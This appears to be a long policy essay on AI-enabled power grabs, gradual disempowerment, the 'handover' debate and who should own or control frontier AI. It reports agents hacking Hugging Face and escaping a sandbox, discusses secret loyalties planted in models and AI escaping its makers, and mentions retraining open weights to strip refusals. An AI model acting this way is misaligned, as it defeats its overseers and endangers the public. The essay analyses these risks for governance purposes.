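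Someone would still have to decide what the law requires in unclear cases. A committee could do it, but if every machine in the country deferred completely to it, its members could stage a coup themselves. A supreme court couldn't do this today because soldiers would ignore it if it declared itself the government. Forethought has no full solution, but suggests testing models on a huge number of strange and controversial cases before anyone relies on them.

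An ambitious leader could try to abolish all these rules. Forethought replies that some would be hard for a leader to remove alone, such as those in contracts, since a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms by itself. The Pentagon's switch from Anthropic to other suppliers makes this less reassuring. Having several suppliers stops any one company from using the state's dependence to extract concessions, but it also lets a president bypass a company that refuses him.

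Forethought also replies, more persuasively, that many people who would take power if it fell into their hands would never work for years to create the opportunity. Rules that only make a coup slow and conspicuous could stop most of them. But the rules have to restrain both executives and officials, because 80,000 Hours warns that strict government oversight of developers could make a coup by executives harder but a coup by officials easier.

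### How much a plotter would still need

Armies are cautious about buying new technology, and human soldiers can still refuse to take part in a coup. Forethought accepts this but expects competition between countries to rush automation, and adds that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup. Those coups succeeded because the rest of the army did not resist. Human officers might be more willing to resist a fleet of drones that obeyed one man, especially if they expected to be replaced next. Partial automation is therefore more dangerous when the automated units guard the capital or control communications than when they carry supplies.

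Competition between developers is a stronger obstacle. If several companies have similar models, their systems can check one another, and no executive has abilities that everyone else lacks. Forethought agrees that the risk would be much higher with a single project. As long as the leading company is typically only weeks ahead, a coup by a company looks remote. Competition restrains a head of state less, because he needs obedient AI systems in his ministries and army more than he needs the best model in the world.

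The need for factories and power stations also restrains a company more than a president, who already has bases, weapons and electricity. In Forethought's scenario, a company first automates much of industry for ordinary commercial reasons, then converts its factories to make weapons when the government tries to break it up. That requires extraordinary technical progress and a government that notices the danger only at the end. On the evidence so far, a takeover by a faction inside the state is therefore more plausible than one by a company, and a company is more dangerous helping such a faction than acting alone.

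The plotter might not even be able to control his own AI. Pistillo and colleagues stress that no developer can guarantee that its agents pursue the goals it intends, and that misaligned agents doing AI research could pass their faults on to their successors. An executive who told such agents to make the next model loyal to him would have to rely on the agents' own report that they had done so. The argument is that if AI can escape its makers' control, it will do so before anyone manages to use it for a coup.

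Forethought answers that its warning holds whether or not developers learn to align AI reliably. If they do, they can align it with one person. If they fail without noticing, a coup might succeed until the AI systems took power from the person who thought he commanded them. The elected government would be gone in both cases. Some of the same precautions would also help in both, because auditors can look for hidden goals without knowing in advance whether someone put them there or they arose by accident.

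80,000 Hours points out that fear of this outcome could deter a sensible plotter. But it also warns that people who believe their rivals are about to seize power may try to seize it first, and someone in that position might use an AI they only half trust.

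## Could power pass to AI systems without anyone seizing it?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose power to AI without anyone plotting a coup. Companies, officials and ordinary users would hand more and more work to AI because it was cheaper or better, until people had little influence over the economy, culture or government. This could happen even if every AI system followed its instructions faithfully.

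Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Rulers, for example, need soldiers, officials and taxpayers. This dependence is less visible than elections but may give people even more influence. If AI could do everything institutions need people for, people would have to rely almost entirely on elections to protect their interests.

### How people could lose influence

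Employers would have reasons to replace people with AI even before it did the work much better. They must pay people a minimum wage, keep them safe and contribute to their pensions, while few such rules apply to AI. A student who expects AI to take over translation will also not spend five years learning to translate, and the resulting shortage of translators gives companies another reason to use AI.

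Wages could be a misleading guide to how far this had gone, since even ten years of rising pay would not prove that workers were safe. In a simplified projection by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first, then collapse before AI can do every task. One explanation is that the few tasks AI cannot do become more valuable, until too many workers are competing for them.

People might grow richer while losing influence. They could live well on shares or government payments while AI systems decided what the economy produced. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, businesses run by AI would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people would struggle to afford necessities in a rich economy.

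Culture depends on people too, because ideas have needed human minds to spread. An idea that ruined the communities that held it tended to lose its followers, which limited the harm it could do. AI could weaken that limit by writing, spreading and even consuming material itself. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney online, the posts ended up in training data, and models from other developers can now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. But Sydney did little damage, and developers usually adjust their products to suppress it, so people can evidently still correct such problems.

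Human culture could also flourish and still become marginal. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have better means of making and sharing art than ever but little influence over the countries around them.

Politicians could stay in office but lose control over decisions. A legislator might ask an AI system which bill to propose, how to word it and what the existing law says. If AI drafted and interpreted most laws, the laws could become so complicated that citizens would need AI to understand their own rights.

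Kulveit and colleagues argue that different parts of society can harm one another as well as correct one another. A government can regulate companies, and public opinion can restrain a government, but tobacco companies spent decades using their wealth to shape both laws and attitudes to smoking. A remedy can also create a new dependence. If people who had lost their wages lived on government payments, they would need the government more than it needed them.

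### When AI profits pay the taxes

Suppose a country taxes wages at 30 per cent and profits at 20 per cent. AI then doubles national income, but wages fall by half. The figures are invented to show the mechanism, and amounts are in billions of dollars.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Wages | 600 | 300 |
| Profits | 400 | 1,700 |
| Tax on wages | 180 | 90 |
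| Tax on profits | 80 | 340 |
| Total tax | 260 | 430 |
| Share of tax that comes from wages | 69% | 21% |

If w is the share of national income that goes to wages, the last row is:

share of tax from wages = 0.3w ÷ (0.3w + 0.2(1 − w))

The formula does not include the size of the economy, so growth alone would not restore the workers' position. The government is much richer after the change, but it has less to fear from its workers. If a tenth of them stopped earning for a year, the government would lose wage tax worth about 7 per cent of its revenue before the change and 2 per cent after. If companies with a tenth of all profits moved abroad, it would lose 3 per cent before and 8 per cent after.

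The finance minister's incentives change too. Building technical colleges used to raise tax revenue because better-trained workers earned more. Now a power line to a data centre brings in more revenue. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states historically expanded schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. They think this need helped turn even dictatorships such as South Korea and Taiwan into democracies after about two generations.

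They compare the minister's new position with that of "rentier states", which live on income from oil or similar sources. Such states can buy the loyalty of the army and the rich without taxing everyone else, and citizens who pay no tax participate less in politics. But Norway has stayed democratic despite its oil, probably because it had been a democracy for decades before the discovery in 1969. Pensioners in rich democracies often receive more from the state than they pay in tax, and parties still compete hard for their votes. So people can keep political influence without bringing in net revenue for the state, at least where elections already work.

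These counterexamples are reassuring about lost tax revenue, but less reassuring about AI as a whole. Norway still needs Norwegians as soldiers, nurses and civil servants. AI could remove several of the ways states depend on their citizens within a generation, and no country has been through that.

### The intelligence curse and Carvalho's tail risk

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine also start from oil states in *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series. They argue that governments and companies that get their income from AI will lose the incentive to invest in people. They put less weight on culture than Kulveit and colleagues do, and more on the choices of powerful people. They therefore want developers to build and widely distribute tools that keep ordinary people economically useful.

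The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho is also more worried about people than about machines. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) retells a television cartoon in which an intelligent yoghurt solves America's problems in return for power over the country. He thinks the yoghurt could equally represent the human elite that AI will create, though most viewers would take it to be AI itself.

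He explores a "tail risk", an unlikely but extremely bad outcome. He assumes that AI reaches human level, automates many kinds of mental work, spreads worldwide through the internet and becomes vital to national security. In this scenario, three mechanisms then amplify AI's effects.

| Mechanism | Further assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Economic concentration | Frontier AI stays expensive and hard to copy, and governments give AI companies favourable rules | A few companies absorb industries such as energy and logistics, and can punish a country by cutting off its AI |
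| The end of mutual dependence | Robots can replace manual workers and soldiers too | Elites have no incentive to pay for public education or a basic income |
| Falling human productivity | People learn fewer skills because they expect to lose to AI | AI overtakes people sooner, even in work they used to do better |

Kulveit and colleagues imagine that the economy could keep growing while people lose control of it. In Carvalho's bleaker scenario, total output could shrink dramatically and inequality would exceed anything in history. He suggests that elites might see no reason for the rest of the population to exist.

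Carvalho notes that only the first mechanism depends on keeping competitors out. Open-weight models make such exclusion less likely, while the shortage of chips and data centres makes it more likely. The second mechanism depends heavily on robots, which so far replace far less human work than chatbots do. It also rests on the assumption that elites support schools only for profit, although many people pay to educate other people's children when they have nothing to gain from it. Carvalho shows how such a collapse could happen if the mechanisms reinforced one another, but not that it is likely. His main remedies are competition policy and changes to political institutions.

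### Is AI a fourth actor in society?

In these accounts, people can lose power to a system that nobody fully directs. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues conclude that some AI systems should count as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, states and enterprises. They call this actor the "Digital Gorilla" because it is present in every discussion of AI policy but everyone ignores it.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues do not claim that AI is conscious or deserves rights. Lawyers treat a company as an actor because of its position in society and its effects, even though it has no mind. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues think lawmakers fall into an "analogy trap" by treating AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure. Each analogy brings in rules that miss something. Under data protection law, for instance, a person can contest an automated decision about themselves but cannot easily contest the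 effect of millions of such decisions on public debate. The researchers propose checks and balances among the four actors, modelled on the separation of powers and federalism.

The comparison with companies is weaker than it looks. A company can own property, sign contracts and pay damages, and a judge can send its directors to prison. None of this is true of an AI system, so a court that called it an actor would still have to find a person or company to punish. Calling the system an actor could even help a developer blame its software.

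Still, the idea is more than a metaphor when no person chose the outcome. For example, ten hospital groups might use AI agents to trade appointments, with each agent trying to shorten its own group's queue. Patients in one town could end up waiting twice as long, although no manager decided this and no single program caused it. To find the cause, an inspector would have to study the agents as a group rather than look only for a company at fault. But the hospitals could still turn the agents off, so the agents would not be a rival power centre.

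### Agents that nobody authorised

In the summer of 2026, AI agents repeatedly did things nobody had authorised. In the best-known case, agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face. Another OpenAI agent escaped from its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it during training. In September, the company paused training and testing of its most capable models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes OpenAI's claim that the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

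These incidents were failures of supervision, in which the developers gave agents tasks and computers but failed to keep them within bounds. The agents did not claim authority over anyone or resist a government trying to stop them, and OpenAI could still halt its own training.

Christiano finds the Hugging Face attack more alarming. He argues that it followed almost the same course as an attempt by AI to take power would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles or aim to take over completely. If developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he thinks the chance of a takeover would be about 50%. The agents' lack of such aims makes the attack a security breach rather than a rebellion. But defences that failed against agents without political ambitions would probably also fail against agents that had them, so the incidents are better evidence of weak defences than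 of hostile AI.

### The dispute over handover

Gradual disempowerment could happen even if everyone opposed it, whereas a handover is a deliberate transfer of important decisions from people to AI. Mills (25 November 2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with discussions inside the company.

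Supporters of handing power to AI argue that if it could cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, more people would die if humans stayed in charge. They compare this to self-driving cars, saying that people should drive much less once the cars are clearly safer than human drivers. But a passenger still chooses where the car goes, and everyone agrees that fewer deaths are better. Governments have to decide how much freedom or money is worth giving up for fewer deaths, and they can't work that out from a safety record.

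Amodei denied the same day that he wanted a handover. In the post, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes at length, he compared rule by AI to autocracy. He wrote that autocrats have always claimed to make better and faster decisions than democracies, but that even if this were true, people should not give up self-determination for efficiency. He treated automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, as a separate question, and his view on it was mixed. He thought AI could save many lives this way, but he might limit its use in building more powerful AI, and slow or stop some uses that destroy jobs too quickly.

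The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* notes that Dario Amodei did not address his earlier remarks in his denial. He told the New York Times in February that people would want AI to take over decisions on which lives or safety depend. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research and order humans around. Both remarks concern particular kinds of work, so they are compatible with his denial. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* fits it less well. He imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, and deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. He added, however, that the systems could derive those judgments from human values.

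thezvi found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements, and suspected that much of the criticism in the Axios report came from OpenAI. The strongest evidence on the other side is an old Anthropic slide, made public through a lawsuit, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". It shows that somebody at the company once thought this way, but not that Amodei did.

His competitors presented themselves as defenders of human control. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman, who had already warned about concentrated power, said that offering to cure cancer in exchange for all control over the future would be "a terrible sales pitch". On 30 November he and Greg Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control. They proposed that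 developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and prove they have enough safeguards before passing each one. According to Constantin, they did not say where the first limit should be or who would check.

Amodei complained that some chief executives repeat slogans about human control without changing their products, which he called "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He has a point, since OpenAI and Meta are also building agents that do more and more without supervision. But the criticism applies to Anthropic too, because Claude writes nearly all the code the company adds to its own systems.

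Dean Ball of OpenAI says there is a "silent consensus" that machines will replace people as the driving force in society. He thinks people in the industry share this expectation because they believe it's inevitable, not because they all think it's good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, rejects this consensus, according to thezvi.

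Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has worked on safety at OpenAI, also wants people to stay in control. In thezvi's summary, Barak suggests that people use AI to monitor AI, which would require well-aligned systems to stay far enough ahead to keep misaligned ones from becoming dangerous to the world. Barak thinks this will fail on the current path. The plan would require a cap on the speed of progress, which he does not know how to set or enforce. thezvi concludes that no company has a real plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligence, and that the only safer choice he knows of is not to build it.

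Almost nobody in this dispute publicly defends letting AI govern. The harder question is whether Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks would hold up in practice. A minister might decide the national budget herself but get the economic forecast, the draft and the summary of public comments from the same AI system. She can reject any of them, but she has nothing else to judge them by. Nobody has handed the government over to the system, yet it may influence the budget more than she does. Kulveit and colleagues fear this kind of change, which a promise never to let AI govern does not prevent.

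### Can people take power back?

Voters could respond by supporting taxes on AI profits and laws that reserve certain decisions for humans. Kulveit and colleagues recommend both, but expect limits on AI to serve mostly as "stopgaps". The more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to evade it, and a country that limits AI may fall behind countries that don't. The risk of falling behind is serious for armies and export industries, which face foreign competitors, but much less serious for courts and welfare offices, which don't.

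Wide ownership of shares in AI companies could give people an income independent of the government. But wealth does not guarantee lasting power. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

Institutions have adapted to new technology before, as when industrial economies built welfare states. That is encouraging, but Carvalho says governments built welfare states to avert socialist revolutions. Workers could threaten to stop the factories because the owners needed their labor. If AI made that threat ineffective, the next adaptation would have to come from voters, or from elites who acted before anyone forced them to.

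Society might also fall into crisis before people lost most of their power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. Frontier AI needs investors, customers and reliable electricity, and mass unemployment could disrupt all three. Such a crisis would do great harm, but it would also give people time and a strong reason to change course.

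The simplest objection is that people can take back whatever they delegate, but with AI there may be no single institution to take it back from. Many parliaments let a central bank set interest rates, for example, and could reclaim that power by passing a law. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), by contrast, classes gradual loss of control as an unintended result of many AI systems, so switching one off would change little.

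Taking power back also requires people who can still do the work. Suppose a tax office gives its assessments to AI and stops hiring assessors. If a tenth of the experienced staff leave each year, about 35 per cent remain after ten years, and few of them will have handled a difficult case recently. Parliament could vote to switch the system off, but the office would need years to train enough people to replace the AI. The office could avoid this by keeping a team that assesses a sample of returns without AI, which would also show how often the system was wrong.

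## Who should control advanced AI?

A parliament can take a decision back from an AI system only if someone has the authority and the means to switch the system off or change its instructions. Who can do this depends on who owns the model, where its computers are and what the law allows. The table compares five arrangements by who could start, stop or redirect a frontier system if everyone followed the rules.

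| Arrangement | Who can start it | Who can stop it | Who can redirect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private developers under regulation | The developer, within legal limits | The developer, a regulator or a court | The developer |
| Partial public ownership | The developer's board | The board, a regulator or a court, and the state as shareholder if it has enough votes or a veto | The board, on which the state may have seats |
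| Full nationalisation | The government | The government, or a court or legislature that it obeys | The government |
| Joint control by several democracies | As many partners as the treaty requires | Enough partners to withhold approval | As many partners as the treaty requires |
| Open-weight release | Anyone with suitable hardware | Each user, for one copy only | Each user |

### Private developers under regulation

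The United States is closest to this arrangement today. Companies decide what to build, and officials can intervene quickly, as the Commerce Department did in June when it made Anthropic suspend Mythos. Private ownership reduces the danger that the state will abuse AI, because officials who want to misuse a model must first get it from a company that can refuse and go to court. But companies are more likely to become dominant themselves, since a few executives decide how the models behave and may know about a new ability months before any regulator does.

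Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, argued for private ownership in June 2026. He opposes both full government ownership and milder forms in which the state takes shares or part of the profits, and prefers broad taxes and general regulations. He argues that if the state owned part of the industry, officials would have to choose which companies and technical methods to support, and the market would stagnate. He notes that some of today's leading developers were unknown to the public a few years ago. That is a good point, although the cost of chips and data centres now keeps most newcomers out.

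Thierer also expects developers under government ownership to compete for officials' favour rather than for customers. His example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated the routes and fares of American airlines. In the late 1970s President Carter asked the economist Alfred Kahn to reform the board, but Kahn concluded that it shielded airlines from competition so thoroughly that it was best to abolish it. Those airlines were private companies, however, so the example counts as much against strict licensing of developers as against government ownership. A safety rule that only three companies could afford to follow, for instance, would protect them from competition.

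Thierer's most serious worry is about speech. People increasingly learn about politics from AI models, and a government with a stake in a developer could quietly press it to change its models' answers. He points to the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who has threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war. The government did not need shares in the broadcasters to make that threat, so private ownership of an AI developer does not remove the danger, though it does leave the company with its own reasons to resist.

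Many voters seem to want AI to remain privately owned but with more rules. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgians want government to regulate AI; most oppose data centers* (2026) reports a telephone poll of 1,000 likely voters in Georgia. Nearly seven in ten, including 61 per cent of Republicans and 82 per cent of Democrats, said the government should do more to regulate AI rather than leave companies to regulate themselves.

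### Public stakes and golden shares

Partial ownership can give the state income, votes or a veto, and the state can have one without the others. Non-voting shares would pay the public a dividend but give it no say over any model. A golden share lets the government veto certain decisions, often without any claim to the profits.

The federal government has acquired stakes in 41 companies during Trump's second term, according to a count by the libertarian Cato Institute cited in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. It holds nearly 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel but has no seats on the board (Thubron, 2026, *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*). The administration used its golden share in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable Illinois plant open, according to R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share*.

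The US government could next take stakes in AI developers. Altman suggested the idea to Trump in 2025, and in July 2026 OpenAI offered the government 5 per cent of its stock, then worth almost $43 billion. According to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*, Altman wants other big American developers to give 5 per cent too, for a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a dividend from oil wealth. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), describes this as Trump demanding a cut in return for not attacking the companies. Trump has not decided. When TIME asked about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said "I might. Maybe I could do that", according to Stan's *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

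Republicans disagree about whether the government should own stakes in AI companies. In June, Trump said that he and the socialist senator Bernie Sanders "aren't that far apart" on some economic questions, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* (2026). Ma's *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (2026) reports that Trump's former AI adviser, David Sacks, warned against nationalisation the same month. The Cato Institute (2026) thinks Trump is mainly interested in deals and public support, while Sanders wants redistribution and control. But if one president took a stake for the dividends, a later president who wanted control would inherit it.

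Sanders introduced his bill on 18 June. It would make AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales pay a one-time tax of half their stock, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the resulting fund could pay every American over $1,000 a year. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* that 69 per cent of people surveyed supported making AI companies hand over half their stock.

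The bill text from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office would put a seven-member commission in charge of the shares. The president would nominate the members from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the House speaker. No more than four could belong to one party, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commission's representatives on company boards could put public safety and workers' welfare ahead of profit, and nobody could sue them for it. These rules would put some limits on the president's control of the shares, but if one party led both chambers, its leaders would draw up all the lists.

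The commission's power to block decisions would depend on its votes, and half of a company's stock does not always carry half the votes. For example, a fund that held only ordinary shares in Anthropic could not outvote the founders' special share on most questions unless the law also changed the company's charter.

The state would also benefit from the companies' growth. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) predicts that the fund's managers would promote chip sales as eagerly as private investors do, and notes that Norway's state fund does not seem to have made oil companies greener by owning their shares. The payouts would add to the pressure to promote growth. The bill allows for payouts of 5 per cent of the fund's value a year, or about $350 billion, without requiring the fund to sell any shares. Much of that money would have to come from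 dividends, but OpenAI and Anthropic still lose money.

The commission could also weaken competition between developers. American law normally forbids one person to be a director of two competing companies. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* objects that the commission's representatives would sit on boards across the whole industry with identical instructions. The bill forbids them to coordinate competitors, but people who share a goal can vote alike without discussing it. If every board followed the commission's lead, the country would have fewer independent developers than the number of companies suggests.

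The R Street Institute uses three European companies to argue that even small government stakes lead to political interference. In 2015 Renault's board wanted each share to carry one vote. The French government temporarily raised its stake from 15 to almost 20 per cent and defeated the proposal, keeping double votes for long-term shareholders like itself. R Street also blames Germany's slow broadband on the state's stake in Deutsche Telekom, though one company's history is not enough to separate that cause from others. France and Germany argued over whose workers should lose their jobs when Airbus's A380 airliner ran late, but the company they created also broke into a market American manufacturers had dominated.

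A government can put pressure on a company without owning any of it. In August 2025 Trump called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over past ties to China, and within days Tan had agreed to give the government a stake in the company. The Los Angeles Times commentary *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026), which discusses newly unsealed court records, describes a threat made on Trump's behalf. Shareholders are suing, accusing the board of approving the deal without knowing all its terms. A ban on government stakes would not have prevented the threat, which came before the deal. But a government that owns shares can also apply pressure in private, without issuing an order that a judge could review.

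### Full nationalisation

Under full nationalisation, the government would own the AI developers and decide what they trained. This would end the danger that a company could defy the state, and officials could stop a risky project without persuading a company to give up profit. It would also put the most capable AI under the control of the people who already command the army and the police.

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that cannot be left to oligarchs. He notes that some of the people building it expect a catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Outsiders cannot tell whether such warnings are sincere or meant to impress investors. Ackerman also attacks a bill drafted by Anthropic that would let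 regulators block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion of damage. He calls this permission to harm up to 50 people. That is unfair, because a threshold for blocking a model does not make harm below it legal. But he has reason to be suspicious of a company that proposes the threshold for its own industry.

These are good reasons not to rely on the companies' word, but they do not show that the government has to own the companies. Inspectors with legal powers could also find out what happens inside them. A state laboratory might even be harder to check, since officials could classify its work.

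In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that the government should take over both companies if investors lose faith in them. They want models that serve democratic values instead of profits, and cite the country's history of developing space and telecommunications technology for the public good. A loss of investor confidence would also lower the price, because the US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. Anthropic and OpenAI together are worth about $3 trillion, more than half of what the federal government collects in a year. So far, investors have backed Anthropic.

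Supporters of public ownership usually appeal to legitimacy. David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute argues in Open Forum's *Gods and demons* that a state, unlike a company, exists to serve all its people and, if it is democratic, answers to them. He quotes Altman as saying "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", though Futurism reports that Altman has also said nationalisation "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory". But a legitimate government can still abuse its power. Judge Lin found that officials had done so by punishing Anthropic for criticising them. A government also answers only to its own voters, so people in other countries would have no more say over a US government laboratory than over a private one.

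The left is also divided over nationalizing AI. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues for going further than Sanders's half share. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) replies that companies designed AI to make labour cheaper and concentrate power, and that public ownership would not change this. If so, a clerk who lost her job to a state-owned model would be no better off than if a company owned it, unless the state shared the money it made with her.

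Some advocates use the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a public electricity company, as a model for AI. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* describes how the US government began building a hydroelectric dam and explosives factories at Muscle Shoals during the First World War. In 1921 the car manufacturer Henry Ford offered to buy the factories and lease the dam, promising cheap fertiliser and a city with a million jobs. Congress refused, and the TVA later expanded public control of the region's electricity.

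The TVA is a better precedent for public data centres than for taking over developers. The government kept something it had already built, and the power lines served private factories and farms. A public compute company could similarly rent chips to universities, small developers and courts on equal terms, which would weaken the few companies that own most data centres. Kim reports calls for public management of computing, electricity and data, and for a government role in models for national defence, code-breaking and nuclear fusion. These proposals fall well short of full nationalisation, and a private company could still train a competing model.

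If Ben Thompson is right that states will assert control over AI once it rivals their armies, nationalisation may come whether or not its supporters have made a convincing case. A president acting in an emergency would have little time to work out the terms, but Congress could still decide in advance who would run a nationalised laboratory, who would inspect it and when it would return to private ownership.

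### Oversight by several democracies

Amodei prefers joint control by several democracies to control by a single government. In the CBS interview that Obsolete quotes, he proposed "some kind of joint governance", which he said would be "the work of years". Obsolete counters that Amodei also thinks very powerful AI could arrive next year, so the companies would make the important decisions before those governments had agreed on anything. It adds that a truly democratic process would begin by asking whether to build such AI at all.

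Joint control can protect people from one bad government only if the partners can stop one another. If n countries take part and k of them must approve a decision, then:

partners needed to approve = k

partners needed to block = n − k + 1

The two numbers always add up to n + 1, so a rule that makes abuse harder also makes deadlock more likely. Suppose five partners decide independently, and each has a 10 per cent chance of supporting an abuse and a 10 per cent chance of opposing a necessary step. The percentages are invented.

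| Approvals required | Chance that the partners approve an abuse | Chance that they block a necessary step |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Five of five | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three of five allies to approve a decision is a less sensible compromise than it looks, because allies do not decide independently. A war might frighten all five into supporting the same abuse. The number of approvals required should also depend on the decision. Starting a dangerous training run could require four, while any two allies could order an emergency stop.

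The treaty would also have to settle where the computers are. If they were all in Texas, the United States could ignore a vote it had lost and keep running the system. A joint project could spread its data centres among the partners, though each new site would give spies another chance to steal the weights. Countries outside the group, especially China, might see the project as a hostile alliance and speed up their own work. An international inspectorate like the one Altman described to his staff could include them more easily, because it would only check each country's work and would not own a shared system.

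### Publishing the weights

An open-weight release moves control to the users. Zuckerberg defends it as part of his balance of power, and dozens of companies asked policymakers in July not to restrict it. A downloaded model protects a country like Chile if a supplier or foreign government cuts off its access. Open weights also let independent researchers look for faults. Because they had the weights, Lamerton and Roger could plant hidden loyalties in models and test whether auditors found them.

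Publishing a model also makes it less valuable to own, because anyone can then offer it for little more than the cost of running it. However, users still depend on developers for the next model.

The case against releasing a model's weights is that nobody can undo it. A developer that sells access can block a user who asks for help with a weapon, but a skilled user of published weights can retrain the model to remove its refusals. A ruler can do the same to a model that would otherwise refuse to monitor dissidents.

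A national ban on downloadable AI models would not remove Chinese models from the internet, so attackers could keep using them while law-abiding American companies lost a cheap product. A ban would achieve more where American developers are well ahead and the ability in question is dangerous. Governments should therefore compare a new model with what people can already download. They have no reason to interfere if it only writes better poetry, but publishing the first model that could guide a beginner through making a virus could cause a disaster that no later rule could repair.

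Delaying a model's release might be enough to protect computer security. A developer could give the model to hospitals, banks and software companies several months before publishing it, so that they could repair the weaknesses it found. Delay helps much less against biological weapons. To guard against those, a developer would have to remove the dangerous knowledge before release or keep the weights private. Both policies depend on tests of what experts can do with a model, but the trial by Hong and colleagues covered only beginners using models from mid-2025.

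### Dividing power under any arrangement

Some safeguards would be useful whoever owned the developers. For example, the government could keep several suppliers with substantially different models, and use those models to check one another's work. Even a nationalised industry could keep two competing laboratories, as the United States did for nuclear weapons at Los Alamos and Livermore.

Courts and legislatures would need their own frontier models. In the scenario by 80,000 Hours, a company dominates the government partly because nobody outside the company has a model good enough to check its forecasts. A parliament could avoid this by paying for its own systems and staff, with no minister able to cut off the service or read the questions. Courts would need their own models most under nationalisation. In Judge Lin's case, the Pentagon claimed that Anthropic could alter Claude during a military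 operation, and the claim failed because Anthropic knew the technology and had a strong reason to disprove it. If the government owned the developer, nobody with that knowledge would be opposing the government in court.

Agents could also refuse to break the law, a proposal called law-following AI. Suppose a police chief tells an agent to find out where an opposition politician has slept for the past month. A merely obedient agent would search the phone records. A law-following agent would first check whether the search required a warrant and, if so, stop unless it found one signed by a judge. It would do the same whether the chief or a junior officer gave the order.

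Such an agent avoids part of Luckey's complaint about companies that set their own limits on the military, because an elected legislature would have written its limits. But it would not have settled Amodei's dispute with the Pentagon, because it would analyse any records of Americans' movements that the government had bought legally. In a dictatorship, it would enforce the dictator's laws.

Lawyers also disagree about what the law is. If the agent accepted any legal opinion from the government's own lawyers, officials could order a memo approving the search. The agent would do better to give court rulings more weight, and to wait for a judge to rule when a serious action was legally doubtful and not urgent. Someone would also have to audit the model for a secret loyalty that switched off this behaviour for one person.

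### Chips that require several approvals

Treaties and company charters work only if people obey them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, April 2025) proposes a design, FlexHEG, that would build some of the rules into the chips. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed case with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which could inspect all the data going in and out. Trying to open the case would erase the secret keys inside and could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

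The guarantee processor can prove facts about the work without revealing it. For example, a country could show that it had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computing, while keeping the model and the exact amount secret. The processor can also enforce rules set by the chip's owner alone or by a group of states jointly, depending on the design.

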